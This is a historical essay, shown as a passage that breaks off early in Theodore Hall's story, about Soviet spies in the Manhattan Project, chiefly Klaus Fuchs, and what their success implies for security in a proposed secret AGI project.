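# Soviet Spies in the Manhattan Project and What They Imply for a Secret AGI Project

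## The bomb project, its sites and its secrecy rules

The Manhattan Project was the wartime program, led by the United States with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took it over in 1942, tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 (the Trinity test) and dropped two on Japan the next month. Its managers hid the work from Germany and Japan, from almost all of Congress and from most of the people doing it. They also tried to hide it from the Soviet Union, then an ally, but failed. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes the bomb that the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949 as virtually identical in design to the Trinity device. Spies inside the project were a large part of the reason for the similarity.

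Some people now want the US government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they often take the Manhattan Project as their model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" from both Washington and Silicon Valley. The choice is understandable, because American secret programs of the Cold War also copied much of the bomb project's method. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) lists hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress among the practices they adopted. But the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival, and anyone who proposes to copy the project has to explain what that leak implies. That depends on what there was to steal and how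 the Army planned to protect it.

### What the bomb required

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and in enough of the right substance, called fissile material, the process multiplies into an explosion. In the 1940s, fissile material meant uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody had a usable amount of either when the project began. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is chemically the same as the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a very small difference in mass. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the project made it by irradiating uranium in nuclear reactors (then called "piles") and extracting it chemically from the radioactive fuel.

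Producing fissile material took most of the project's money and labor, and it also set the order of work. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of the bomb laboratory, explains that there was little need to study the explosion in detail until the production problems were on the way to being solved. After that, the designers had to have the bomb ready by the time enough material arrived. A physicist writing in Inference (2021) argues that the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon spread long ago, but that fissile material is still much harder to get.

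The gun-type bomb, the simpler of the two wartime designs, fires one piece of fissile material into another. The design worked with uranium-235, which the Hiroshima bomb used. Los Alamos had also planned a plutonium gun, but in 1944 physicists there found that plutonium from reactors contains some plutonium-240, an isotope whose nuclei often split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun, those neutrons would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart after releasing only a little of its energy.

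Plutonium therefore needed implosion, in which surrounding explosives squeeze a plutonium core much faster than a gun can bring two pieces together. The squeeze has to be even from all sides, but the blast from an ordinary charge spreads outward from the point of ignition. An explosive lens is a charge shaped so that the blast travels inward evenly. The Trinity and Nagasaki bombs were both implosion bombs. A good physicist could think of the gun-type bomb unaided, but implosion took Los Alamos a long run of calculation and experiment, some of which a foreign program could skip if it received the results.

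### The sites and the people

Two university laboratories did much of the early research. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, whose name was a cover, worked on reactors and plutonium. The Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California, developed a way to separate uranium-235 with powerful magnets. The Army then built factories based on this research, often before it was complete. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one plant used the Berkeley method and another used gaseous diffusion, in which uranium in gas form passes through porous barriers and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. Oak Ridge also had a pilot reactor. Hanford, in Washington State, had the full-scale reactors for plutonium. The Army pursued four production processes at once because nobody could be sure which would work, and its official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) has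 a chapter on each.

The laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. British, Canadian and refugee scientists at a laboratory in Montreal designed a heavy-water reactor, which was built at Chalk River, Ontario.

At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, including construction workers and soldiers, by AI Frontiers' count. Only a small share of them worked at Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory called for about a hundred scientists, but its working population then doubled roughly every nine months, Hawkins and colleagues report. Senior scientists were usually well known to people already there, but as the laboratory grew it needed junior scientists and technicians in far greater numbers. From late 1943 it filled many of those places with technically trained soldiers, whom the Army assigned through a unit called the Special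 Engineer Detachment.

British scientists worked at several of the American sites, including Los Alamos, under an agreement between the two governments. Britain had its own bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, which according to the International Churchill Society (2023) had been in development since 1941. Cooperation went badly at first. British officials who visited in late 1942 thought the Americans had already divided up information too finely for efficient work, and they soon concluded that the Americans were using security as an excuse to withhold it. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), signed on August 19, reasoning that the work would go faster if British and American "brains and resources" were pooled. A letter from Churchill in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that Canada got a seat on the committee that oversaw the arrangement.

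### The rules as the Army designed them

When President Roosevelt approved the Army's program in March 1942, he required "absolute secrecy." Officials came to read this as an order to conceal even the existence of a secret project, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command that September, was responsible for carrying it out. The security system's stated purpose was to keep the Axis powers, especially Germany, from learning of the bomb or speeding up their own work. Groves also wanted to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data.

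Groves's main tool was compartmentalization, which meant limiting what each person knew about the project. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes the regulations, which had two basic rules: people could receive information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as they needed. Supervisors were to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." He also thought it made people more productive, because it kept scientists working on their assigned tasks rather than on whatever interested them.

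The Army applied the principle well beyond the laboratories. It split up plant blueprints so that no one could infer the whole from a part. Suppliers were not allowed to manufacture and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms. Most workers did not know what their own plant produced, and officials at the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge gave workers a plausible but false explanation. In Congress, the War Department had briefed seven leaders by mid-1944, mainly because it needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year and could no longer find the money without their help. The other members voted for the funds without knowing their purpose.

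At Los Alamos the color of a person's badge showed how much he or she could know. Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, which Inference quotes, describes four grades:

- Yellow, for guards and others who could enter the technical area but could learn nothing classified.
- Blue, for clerks and warehouse staff, who could see such things as schedules and rosters but no technical information.
- Red, for technicians and secretaries, who might know a great deal about their own task and nothing past it.
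- White, for the scientific staff.

Security officers decided how secret each subject was, reviewed contracts and official correspondence, and checked how contractors stored their documents. They gave code names to places, materials and the better-known scientists. Plutonium was "94," and the physicist Arthur Compton traveled as A. H. Comas. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, every worker signed a pledge of silence. Army censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything revealing, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to voluntarily avoid mentioning atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects.

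During 1943 a rumor spread at Los Alamos that someone was secretly opening private mail. Groves had the matter investigated, and the investigators found nothing. But many of the staff decided they would rather have their mail censored openly than suspect it was being done secretly, so the Army began open censorship in December.

Background checks were the most flexible part of the security system. Investigators ran a routine check on each employee and a fuller one if the first turned up something doubtful or too little information, which was common with scientists recently arrived from abroad. Trained people were scarce and Groves put speed before everything else, so officials weighed a person's risk against his usefulness. Officials had made this trade-off even before the Army was involved. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed some political petitions,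 and Vannevar Bush, the science administrator then in charge of the work, overruled the Navy. In a letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Bush reasoned that a physicist who might be a risk was safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it.

The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theoretical physicist whom Groves chose to direct Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes for years, and his wife and brother were former party members. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still have connections with the party and listed replacing him as one option. The next month Groves ordered that he be cleared regardless of what his file contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project." Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have agreed. He was probably right about Oppenheimer,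 but a system that allows this exception for the director can allow it for others, and each exception depends heavily on the judgment of the person who makes it.

The Americans did not make that judgment for members of the British mission. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared its own people, including Klaus Fuchs.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves at first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory, with its scientists serving as uniformed officers. Oppenheimer did not necessarily object to the uniforms, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, but he insisted that people inside the laboratory be able to talk to one another.

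He and the scientists he was recruiting reasoned that nobody could list in advance the problems the bomb would raise, or say who would need to know what. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve those problems together, to a deadline set by the arrival of the fissile material. Many of the recruits came from other war research, where they had seen what happened when officials blocked the normal exchange of information in a laboratory. Groves had the usual military argument that a person cannot give away what he does not know. He also saw the scientists' work differently from the way they did. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) describes him as regarding it as crucial, but as only one of many critical parts of the enterprise.

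The scientists accepted tighter security around the laboratory in exchange for free discussion inside it, which was one reason for choosing such a remote site. In a letter of February 1943, Groves and his scientific adviser James Conant made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff. No Army officer would control what scientists said to each other, but Oppenheimer would answer for it if they talked too freely outside. The letter still provided for making the staff commissioned officers once the dangerous work began, in 1944 at the earliest, but this never happened. In June 1943 Oppenheimer set out the rules for sharing information in a memo that Wellerstein reads as a compromise between the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted and the compartmentalization that Groves wanted.

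The most contentious result was the Colloquium, a weekly meeting open to all scientific staff, defined as those with scientific degrees or equivalent training. Hawkins and colleagues write that it was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on narrow technical grounds and seemed to carry the greatest security risk, because anyone who attended regularly would have a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. They add that the meeting was meant to provide that picture. It gave the staff a sense of common effort, and withholding essential science would have defeated its purpose. Speakers sometimes left out numbers or matters of mainly military value. David Hawkins, who wrote this part of the history, had handled security for the laboratory's civilian staff, so he had reason to play down the risk he acknowledges.

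For about a year and a half, Los Alamos staff could not travel beyond a limited local area or see outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. An account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts the limit at 100 miles, once a month, and describes counterintelligence officers listening in the hotels and bars of Santa Fe. Staff still wrote letters, which censors read, and some of them traveled. Inside the fence, the scientific staff talked more freely than almost anyone else in the project. AI Frontiers therefore overstates the restrictions when it says that Los Alamos personnel had no communication with the outside world and could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. Los Alamos did not have strict internal compartments, so it is not a model for planners who want them.

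Groves succeeded in restricting contact between sites. Nobody could travel from one to another without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. An agreement of June 1943 named the people at Chicago and Los Alamos who could exchange information and the subjects they could discuss. It excluded the production reactors, weapon design and most of the production schedule. These limits soon disrupted planning at Los Alamos, which needed to know when fissile material would arrive. The estimates it received that summer contradicted one another, and its governing board declared sensible scheduling impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit Oak Ridge until November.

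The total delay caused by the compartments is hard to estimate. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that without them the project could have had uranium-235 eighteen months earlier. Szilard had fought the policy throughout, and nobody can check his figure. James Franck, another Chicago scientist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but said in the same speech that the policy had lost the project a great deal of talent and time. I put more weight on the scheduling trouble than on either man's hindsight, because it is a specific delay in the laboratory's own record.

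### The Soviet services and their couriers

Two rival Soviet services, the NKGB (state security, later the KGB) and the GRU (military intelligence), ran spies in North America. The NKGB did most of the atomic spying. Each service had its own officers, sources and line to Moscow, but a source could pass from one to the other. Fuchs, for example, began with the GRU in Britain and ended with the NKGB.

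Soviet intelligence officers in the United States mostly worked under cover as diplomats, consular staff or trade officials. The wartime alliance made this easy because the Soviet Union needed a large staff in the country to handle American aid, and the National Counterintelligence Center describes that staff as a more than adequate pool for espionage. Neither the American nor the British secret service had a single agent in Moscow during the war, according to the Department of Energy. Soviet officers also had help from American Communists and sympathizers, some of whom worked in war industries or knew people who did. The officers could argue to such people that Washington was delaying victory by withholding information from an ally. Once Moscow grasped the importance of the bomb, it gave the subject the code name ENORMOZ and pressed its American stations to find sources inside the project.

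The FBI watched Soviet officials, and a physicist seen with a vice consul would have drawn suspicion. Soviet intelligence services therefore used couriers, who carried material from a source to an intelligence officer so that the two did not have to meet. A courier was typically an American with an ordinary job. The courier met the source at a prearranged time and place, gave a recognition signal, took the papers and handed them to the officer at a separate meeting.

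The arrangement also limited what any one person could betray, as Groves's compartments were meant to. Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time and passing information to the Soviet Union, but none of them knew that either of the others was a spy.

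## Klaus Fuchs, the physicist cleared by Britain

Of the three Los Alamos spies, Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the most. He was a German-born theoretical physicist who worked on uranium separation in New York and then on the plutonium bomb in New Mexico, and he supplied written reports on both. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, ranked him far above the other atomic spies it covered. The staff did not know about Hall, but later historians have mostly still ranked Fuchs first. He rarely had to get around the project's limits on who could know what, because his jobs entitled him to almost everything he passed on.

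### From Kiel to Birmingham

Fuchs's father was a Lutheran pastor who later became a Quaker and belonged to the Social Democratic Party. Fuchs joined the same party as a student at Leipzig, then broke with it at Kiel and joined the Communists. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, he learned that the police meant to arrest him and went into hiding. The Communist Party told him to finish his studies abroad because it expected to need people with technical training after a revolution in Germany. He reached England that September, earned a doctorate at Bristol in 1937 and moved to Edinburgh to work under the physicist Max Born.

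Few of Fuchs's colleagues noticed his politics. Hans Bethe, who met him at Bristol in 1934 and later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs never joined in the other young physicists' political arguments. But Fuchs told the FBI in May and June 1950 that he had served on a committee at Bristol that helped the Spanish Republic, and that from Edinburgh he had arranged for leaflets to be sent into Germany for the Communist Party. He also belonged to the party's underground section in England. He said Jürgen Kuczynski, another German refugee, was regarded as its leader.

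When Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in 1940, Britain interned nearly all German nationals. It sent Fuchs to a camp on the Isle of Man and then to one in Canada. Edinburgh University asked for his release so that he could resume his research, and he was back in Britain in January 1941. The journalist Kurt Singer, whom the Joint Committee quotes, thought that Fuchs's communism had begun to fade and that the camp revived it. But Fuchs's leaflets and party membership suggest that it had not faded much.

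In May 1941 Fuchs moved to Birmingham to help Rudolf Peierls, also a refugee physicist, with war work that nobody had explained to him, which turned out to be the theory of gaseous diffusion for the British bomb project. Once he understood its purpose, he decided to inform the Soviet Union and made contact through a fellow Communist. He later said that nobody had approached him.

Fuchs told British investigators that he made his offer in 1942, and the prosecution used that date. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* gives September 1941 instead. The earlier date fits better with his account that he acted when he learned what the work was for, and it would place his offer within months of Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. Moscow was not yet convinced that the bomb was real. Cook, in *Radioactive Leak*, writes that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that reports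 of British and American atomic research were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Fuchs was doing some of the calculations, so he could help settle that doubt.

In Britain Fuchs met GRU agents every two or three months. One of them, Kuczynski's sister Ursula Beurton, recalled that two minutes would have been enough to hand over the papers, but a short walk together looked less suspicious than parting at once. At first Fuchs thought he would tell Moscow only that the work existed. His contacts wanted details, so he gave them his own papers and later other information he had.

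### What British security knew

Soon after Fuchs arrived in Britain, the security services received a report, originating with the Gestapo, that he was a Communist. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in March 1950 that the Gestapo had been accusing everybody of communism at the time, and that the security services had investigated and found nothing to support the charge. Investigators in 1940 and 1941 found no ties between Fuchs and British Communists and described him as absorbed in his research. When he applied for citizenship, the Birmingham police found no political activity either, and he became a British subject in the summer of 1942.

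These inquiries missed Fuchs's most important Communist contacts. The Communists he worked with most closely were German refugees, and the prosecutor later said that the go-between who put him in touch with Soviet intelligence was a foreigner whom the authorities had not recognized as a Communist. The novelist Rebecca West wrote that an aliens tribunal in 1939 knew of Fuchs's party membership and took it as proof that he was anti-Nazi. If so, officials had a source for his membership other than the Gestapo. But West got several dates in the case wrong, and Attlee's account contradicts hers.

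Officials also had a strong reason to accept a reassuring answer about Fuchs, because few physicists in Britain could do his work. In May 1942 his employers recommended that he receive citizenship. Attlee, defending his own security services, maintained that only a totalitarian secret police could have found Fuchs out. At least one recollection counts against that claim. Martin Deutsch, a physicist who had known Fuchs at Los Alamos, told the FBI about a party at Peierls's house in England at Christmas 1948, where someone said that Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party before the war and that British security was looking into it. Deutsch was recalling party talk after the arrest, so the details may be wrong. But if he was right, people around Fuchs were discussing his past a year before he confessed.

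### How the Americans accepted the certificate

Fuchs joined the British mission to the United States in late 1943. Because Groves had accepted the British assurances, the Army never asked for an investigation of Fuchs or the other members. That November the head of Army intelligence asked the State Department to hurry the visas because the party was about to sail. The FBI had agreed with the Army in April 1943 not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb project unless the Army asked.

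The FBI compiled this account after Fuchs's arrest, when it had reason to blame others. The Joint Committee's staff, who had less at stake, agree with it on the main point. They explain that the Army did not question the evidence behind the assurances because Britain was a sovereign nation, and that nobody could investigate Fuchs's early life while Germany was an enemy country.

An American background check in 1943 might have found little. The best lead in the United States was Fuchs's sister Kristel, who lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and whose husband had been a Communist Party member there. But the Army could have asked London what it knew about Fuchs and why it had cleared him. An honest answer would have included the Gestapo report, and Groves could then have decided for himself whether the British were right to dismiss it. Instead, Groves admitted Fuchs without seeing a file on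 him, although he had read Oppenheimer's file before deliberately making an exception for him.

### New York and the diffusion plant

Britain had decided in 1943 not to build its own gaseous diffusion plant, and it sent its specialists to help with the American one at Oak Ridge. Two groups in New York were working on it, one at Columbia University and the other at the Kellex Corporation, an engineering contractor. Most of the British engineers were of little use because the American machinery was so different from theirs. The theory was much the same, so Peierls, Fuchs and a third physicist stayed to help with that.

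Two Americans who had worked with Fuchs, Karl Cohen and Manson Benedict, wrote to the Joint Committee in 1951 about what he had learned. Cohen had led the theoretical work at Columbia, and Benedict had led process development at Kellex. Fuchs's main task was to calculate how disturbances in the flow of gas would affect the plant's output. For this he had to know the plant's planned size, operation and output, and Kellex gave him the figures. The Army's visitor passes specified whom he could see, what he could discuss and on which dates, and he kept within those limits. Less than three weeks after landing he attended a meeting at which Groves and his advisers reviewed whether the whole plant was feasible.

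Cohen thought that Fuchs also knew how the project was making the porous barriers, the hardest part of the plant. Benedict was less sure, because Fuchs's contact with the process had ended long before the plant started up and he may not have learned which type of barrier the engineers chose. Benedict also wrote that the British calculations were helpful but not vital. The Americans had therefore shown Fuchs the design of an enormous plant in return for fairly modest help.

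Cohen also noted that British theorists, unlike the Americans, worked on every part of the bomb problem. He believed that Fuchs understood the American program as a whole by the end of 1943, and that he knew the theory of diffusion well enough to reconstruct the plan for the plant from scattered information. Compartmentalization gave little protection against someone who could do that.

Fuchs described what he had handed over in a statement to Michael Perrin, a British atomic energy official, later published as *Appendix B. Klaus Fuchs's Confession to Michael Perrin, January 30, 1950*. While in New York, he had passed on the British office's technical reports, many of which he had written himself. One of them, a paper on fluctuations in a diffusion plant, led to his exposure five years later. The FBI matched it to a June 1944 document mentioned in wartime Soviet cables that American codebreakers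 had decrypted.

### Harry Gold

In the United States, the NKGB handled Fuchs through a courier, Harry Gold, whose name Fuchs never knew. Gold was a chemist from Philadelphia who had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1936, mostly on industrial processes. He had reported to an officer at Amtorg, a Soviet trading company in New York, and from 1944 he reported to Anatoli Yakovlev, the Soviet vice consul.

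Fuchs had arranged the first New York meeting before he left England. He remembered three or four more, while Spartacus Educational counts five in all. The meetings were usually short. Gold sometimes asked technical questions, and Fuchs had the impression that someone else had written them.

Fuchs could explain a point in conversation, but he mostly passed information in writing. The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who knew him at Los Alamos, told the FBI that only a highly skilled scientist could have carried away an oral account of the bomb, whereas a few pages of memoranda could have given Soviet scientists detailed knowledge of it no matter who carried them.

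### Los Alamos and the Trinity design

Fuchs almost didn't go to Los Alamos. In June 1944 London asked whether he should come home to work on another project. Peierls, who had already moved to New Mexico, replied that Fuchs should return if London was serious about the other project, but that Los Alamos would welcome him. London decided that Los Alamos came first, and Fuchs arrived there on August 14.

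Fuchs joined Bethe's theoretical division and worked on implosion. Bethe called him one of the division's most valuable people, so he was speeding up the American bomb while he reported on it to Moscow. Groves ranked him just below the top members of the British mission. His access was wider than that rank suggests, because members of the mission could see all information and reports, including those on work they had no part in. Bethe told the FBI that Fuchs knew as much secret information as anyone and did not have to ask many questions to find out what was going on.

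The move to New Mexico interrupted his contact with Gold for about six months. In February 1945 Fuchs took a vacation at his sister's house in Cambridge, and Gold met him there. Fuchs had told the laboratory where he was going and on what dates. When he returned, he truthfully reported that he had kept to his itinerary.

Fuchs told Perrin that the papers he gave Gold on that visit summarized the problem of making a bomb as he then understood it. In them he explained why plutonium would not work in a gun-type weapon and why Los Alamos had turned to implosion. Soviet physicists could have worked this out for themselves, but only after making enough reactor plutonium to discover the difficulty.

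Gold traveled to Santa Fe in June 1945, and Fuchs gave him a description and a sketch of the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos was about to test. Fuchs had written the description there, where he could check it against the files. On the same trip Gold picked up papers from Greenglass, so one courier could now identify two sources whom Soviet intelligence had otherwise kept apart.

The two men met again in Santa Fe after Fuchs watched the Trinity test. By then the Soviet Union wanted to know about production as well as design, and Fuchs reported how fast the Americans were making uranium-235 and plutonium. These figures would help Moscow estimate how many bombs the United States could build. Fuchs also knew of the laboratory's plans for improved bombs. He stayed at the laboratory until June 1946, ten months after the war ended.

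Gold later testified that Fuchs was afraid British troops, who had reached Kiel before the Russians, would find the Gestapo's file on his student politics there. He had good reason to worry, because in June 1945 the FBI's man in London had sent Washington a list that the German police had drawn up before the invasion of Russia, which gave Fuchs's name, his date and place of birth, and the Gestapo office in Kiel. The FBI had no open inquiry to connect it with. In 1946 Canadian investigators of a Soviet spy ring found Fuchs's name in a notebook belonging to one of the men they questioned, and they gave the notebook to the British. It contained hundreds of other names, and nobody followed up on his.

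### Harwell

Back in England, Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the new British atomic research center. Gold testified that he and Fuchs had agreed on how Fuchs's next contact would recognize him. Fuchs was to stand outside a London underground station at eight in the evening on the first Saturday of the month, with five books tied in string in one hand and two in the other. The contact would carry a joke book by Bennett Cerf. Fuchs told his interrogator that the London meetings began in early 1947 and took place about every two months, always with the same man. He could now report British plans as well as what he remembered of the American ones.

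In November 1947 Fuchs visited Washington for a conference at which British, American and Canadian scientists discussed which wartime secrets their governments could release. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, relied on British assurances in clearing him, as Groves had. Its staff let him see only unclassified instruments during a 70-minute visit to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. Robert Bacher, a commissioner who attended the conference, believed that Fuchs heard no weapons information that he had not already learned at Los Alamos. The precautions probably kept him from learning much that was new, but he had already passed on the most valuable secrets.

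### The dispute over the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which releases far more energy. Bethe said in 1950 that Fuchs had not worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos but could read all the documents. Fuchs had worked on it, but Bethe probably didn't know because he had left the laboratory in January 1946. That April, Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent application for a way to ignite fusion fuel. Fuchs gave the design to his Soviet contact in London in March 1948.

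Some writers consider this an important contribution to the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who studied the design in 2010, thought it helped the Soviet Union very little. The design contained an early form of an idea that the Americans used in their successful design of 1951. But the idea was part of a scheme that could not work, because it relied on a fusion reaction spreading by itself through a long body of fuel, and a reader in 1948 could not have known which part was worth keeping.

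Soviet documents that have since come out in Russia support a third view, that Fuchs helped persuade the Soviet leadership to start a serious hydrogen-bomb program earlier than it would have otherwise. An official who assessed his material for Beria predicted that it would shorten the work. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, considered some of its ideas new and used it to argue for a full program. Both men had an interest in making the material sound important, since the official handled stolen secrets and Kurchatov wanted resources, but the documents still make this view likely. They do not show that Fuchs supplied the design that eventually worked.

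### The confession

The decrypted cables led British investigators to Fuchs in the autumn of 1949, but they were too secret to use in court, so the security service, MI5, needed him to confess. Fuchs told Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, that his father was taking a post at Leipzig, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The MI5 interrogator William Skardon used this news as an obvious reason to talk to Fuchs about Fuchs's position at a secret laboratory.

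When Skardon accused him in December of passing information to the Soviet authorities, Fuchs answered, "I don't think so." He continued to deny it for about a month and asked to see the evidence. On January 24, 1950, he asked Skardon to come to his house, told him his life story again without admitting anything, and said that Skardon would never persuade him to talk. After lunch he changed his mind. He dictated a full statement at the War Office in London on January 27, and the police arrested him on February 2.

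Fuchs seems to have badly misjudged his position. He told Skardon that he might have to leave Harwell, but he thought he could easily find a university post. He worried more about what his conduct would do to his friends at Harwell. According to a file description from Britain's National Archives, the conviction rested solely on his confession, and the investigation itself produced no evidence of his espionage. If Fuchs had kept denying the charge, the government might have been able to do little more than remove him from secret work.

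### How far to trust his account

Fuchs described his spying to Skardon and Perrin in January 1950 and to the FBI's Hugh Clegg and Robert Lamphere between May 20 and June 2. The British government had at first refused to let the FBI question him, because no foreign agency had ever questioned a prisoner in a British jail. By the time it agreed, Fuchs had told his story several times. According to the FBI's summary, he gave its agents essentially the same information he had given the British, with more detail in places.

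He also left things out on purpose. In the extract printed in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that go-betweens had trusted him with their lives and that he might never be able to give them away. He agreed to see the FBI only if he did not have to answer personal questions about his friends. The agents then asked about one Los Alamos colleague after another, and each time he said that he knew of no spying or Communist activity. He may well have been telling the truth, but since he had refused in advance to discuss his friends, he would probably have given the same answer if he were lying.

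The FBI found Gold by sifting more than a thousand possible suspects. Many newspaper stories wrongly said that Fuchs led the FBI to him. Fuchs could give neither a name nor an accurate description. He did not recognize Gold in still photographs, and identified him from film only after Gold had confessed.

Fuchs's signed statement to Skardon makes the information he passed on sound more general than it was. In it, he said that the worst thing he had done was to reveal "the principle of the design of the plutonium bomb." The Joint Committee's staff, who had access to the full confession and the Perrin interview, wrote that he had sent extensive quantitative data, and three days after the statement he told Perrin about the sketch.

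Fuchs also claimed that he had begun to have doubts at Harwell and had held material back, although he could not say exactly when or how. He may have passed on less, but he handed over the hydrogen-bomb design in March 1948, well after the doubts had supposedly started, and did not stop spying until February or March 1949.

The British and American governments kept both statements secret for years, partly because they could not be sure that every item had reached Moscow intact. The Joint Committee's staff considered whether Fuchs had confessed to more than he had done, in the hope that newspapers would print secrets he had failed to deliver. They had no evidence for this. The Perrin statement is probably a fair outline of what he gave the Soviets, because it agrees with the decrypted cables and Gold's testimony where they overlap, but it may not be complete.

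### Motives

Fuchs said he had spied because he was a Communist, and nothing in the record suggests a better explanation. He told the FBI that his work for the Soviet Union came from the same conviction as his work for the party in Germany. During the war he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. The Soviets paid him too little for money to have been a motive. He took small sums for expenses and, after the war, £100 as a token of his loyalty.

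Fuchs had sworn allegiance to the king when he became British. He told Skardon that he took the oath seriously, but his conscience left him free to act for humanity. He described keeping his friendships in one compartment of his mind and his spying in another. He called this "controlled schizophrenia," which West thought was a grand name for lying.

Fuchs's colleagues saw very little that would have given him away. Arnold had thought him exceptionally careful about security. Richard Feynman, who talked with him almost every night at Los Alamos, remembered discussing politics with him but could not recall a single opinion that Fuchs held. According to Deutsch, almost every scientist there discussed whether to tell the Russians about the bomb, and some argued that scientists should do so themselves if Washington would not. Fuchs was the only one Deutsch knew of who stayed out of these discussions.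 A security officer looking for outspoken sympathizers would therefore have suspected nearly all the other scientists before Fuchs.

### The sentence

Fuchs's trial, in London on March 1, 1950, lasted less than an hour and a half. He pleaded guilty to four counts of communicating information that might be useful to an enemy. He was not charged with treason, although London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* calls the conviction that. The Soviet Union had been Britain's ally for much of the time in question. The offenses carried a maximum penalty of 14 years in prison, which Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, imposed. American law would have allowed a death sentence for espionage in wartime, and members of the Joint Committee suggested seeking his extradition, but the treaty with Britain probably did not permit it.

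The government later took away his British nationality. He served about nine years in prison, with time off for good behavior, and then moved to East Germany, where he went back to work as a physicist.

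## Theodore Hall, the volunteer who was never charged

Theodore Hall was an American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, more than six months before Fuchs. He began passing information from there about four months before Fuchs did. He volunteered to spy, seeking out a Soviet officer before any knew of him. American codebreakers later found his name in a wartime Soviet cable, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him. He died in 1999.

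The fullest record of what Hall did comes from Soviet files. *Yellow Notebook No.1* (2007) consists of extracts that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied by hand from the agency's files in the 1990s. Russia's foreign intelligence service had given him access for a book he was writing with an American scholar. According to the Wilson Center, he saw only the first volume of the file on atomic spying, so his notes are incomplete. Some of them can be checked against Venona, the American decryption of Soviet cables.

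### Hired at 18

Hall was the son of a New York furrier. His brother Edward, eleven years older, taught him algebra when Hall was in grade school. He entered Queens College at 14 and later transferred to Harvard to study physics. At Queens he belonged to the Young Communist League, but he lost enthusiasm for it because he found its leaders narrow-minded. At Harvard he organized for the steelworkers' union at a plant in Fall River, Massachusetts. A Harvard professor, John Van Vleck, recommended him to the Manhattan Project, and he arrived at Los Alamos on January 28, 1944, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*.

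A routine background check could easily have missed Hall's membership in the League, because he had been an ordinary member in his mid-teens at a college he had since left. Officials were also short of junior physicists and had little reason to look harder. The check could be a real obstacle for others with this kind of past. In 1942 a chemist on the project warned a friend, who was secretly a Soviet agent and had been a well-known student organizer for the League, that the FBI would find that work in university records.

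Hall first helped with measurements for the uranium bomb and then worked on implosion experiments, where he eventually led a team. His degree also allowed him to attend the Colloquium, which covered the whole laboratory's work. The Army drafted him around the end of 1944 but left him in the same job. He found it harder to get permission to travel as a soldier.

### The search for a Soviet official

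Hall went to New York on leave in October 1944 and met his friend and former Harvard roommate Saville Sax, who also belonged to the Young Communist League. Soviet officers in New York later told Moscow that handing over a report had been Sax's idea.

Hall did not want to go to the Soviet consulate or Amtorg, the trading company. He tried Artkino, which distributed Soviet films, and told its director that he had an important military matter to discuss. The director sent him to Sergey Kurnakov, a military journalist on a Russian-language newspaper who also worked for the NKGB.

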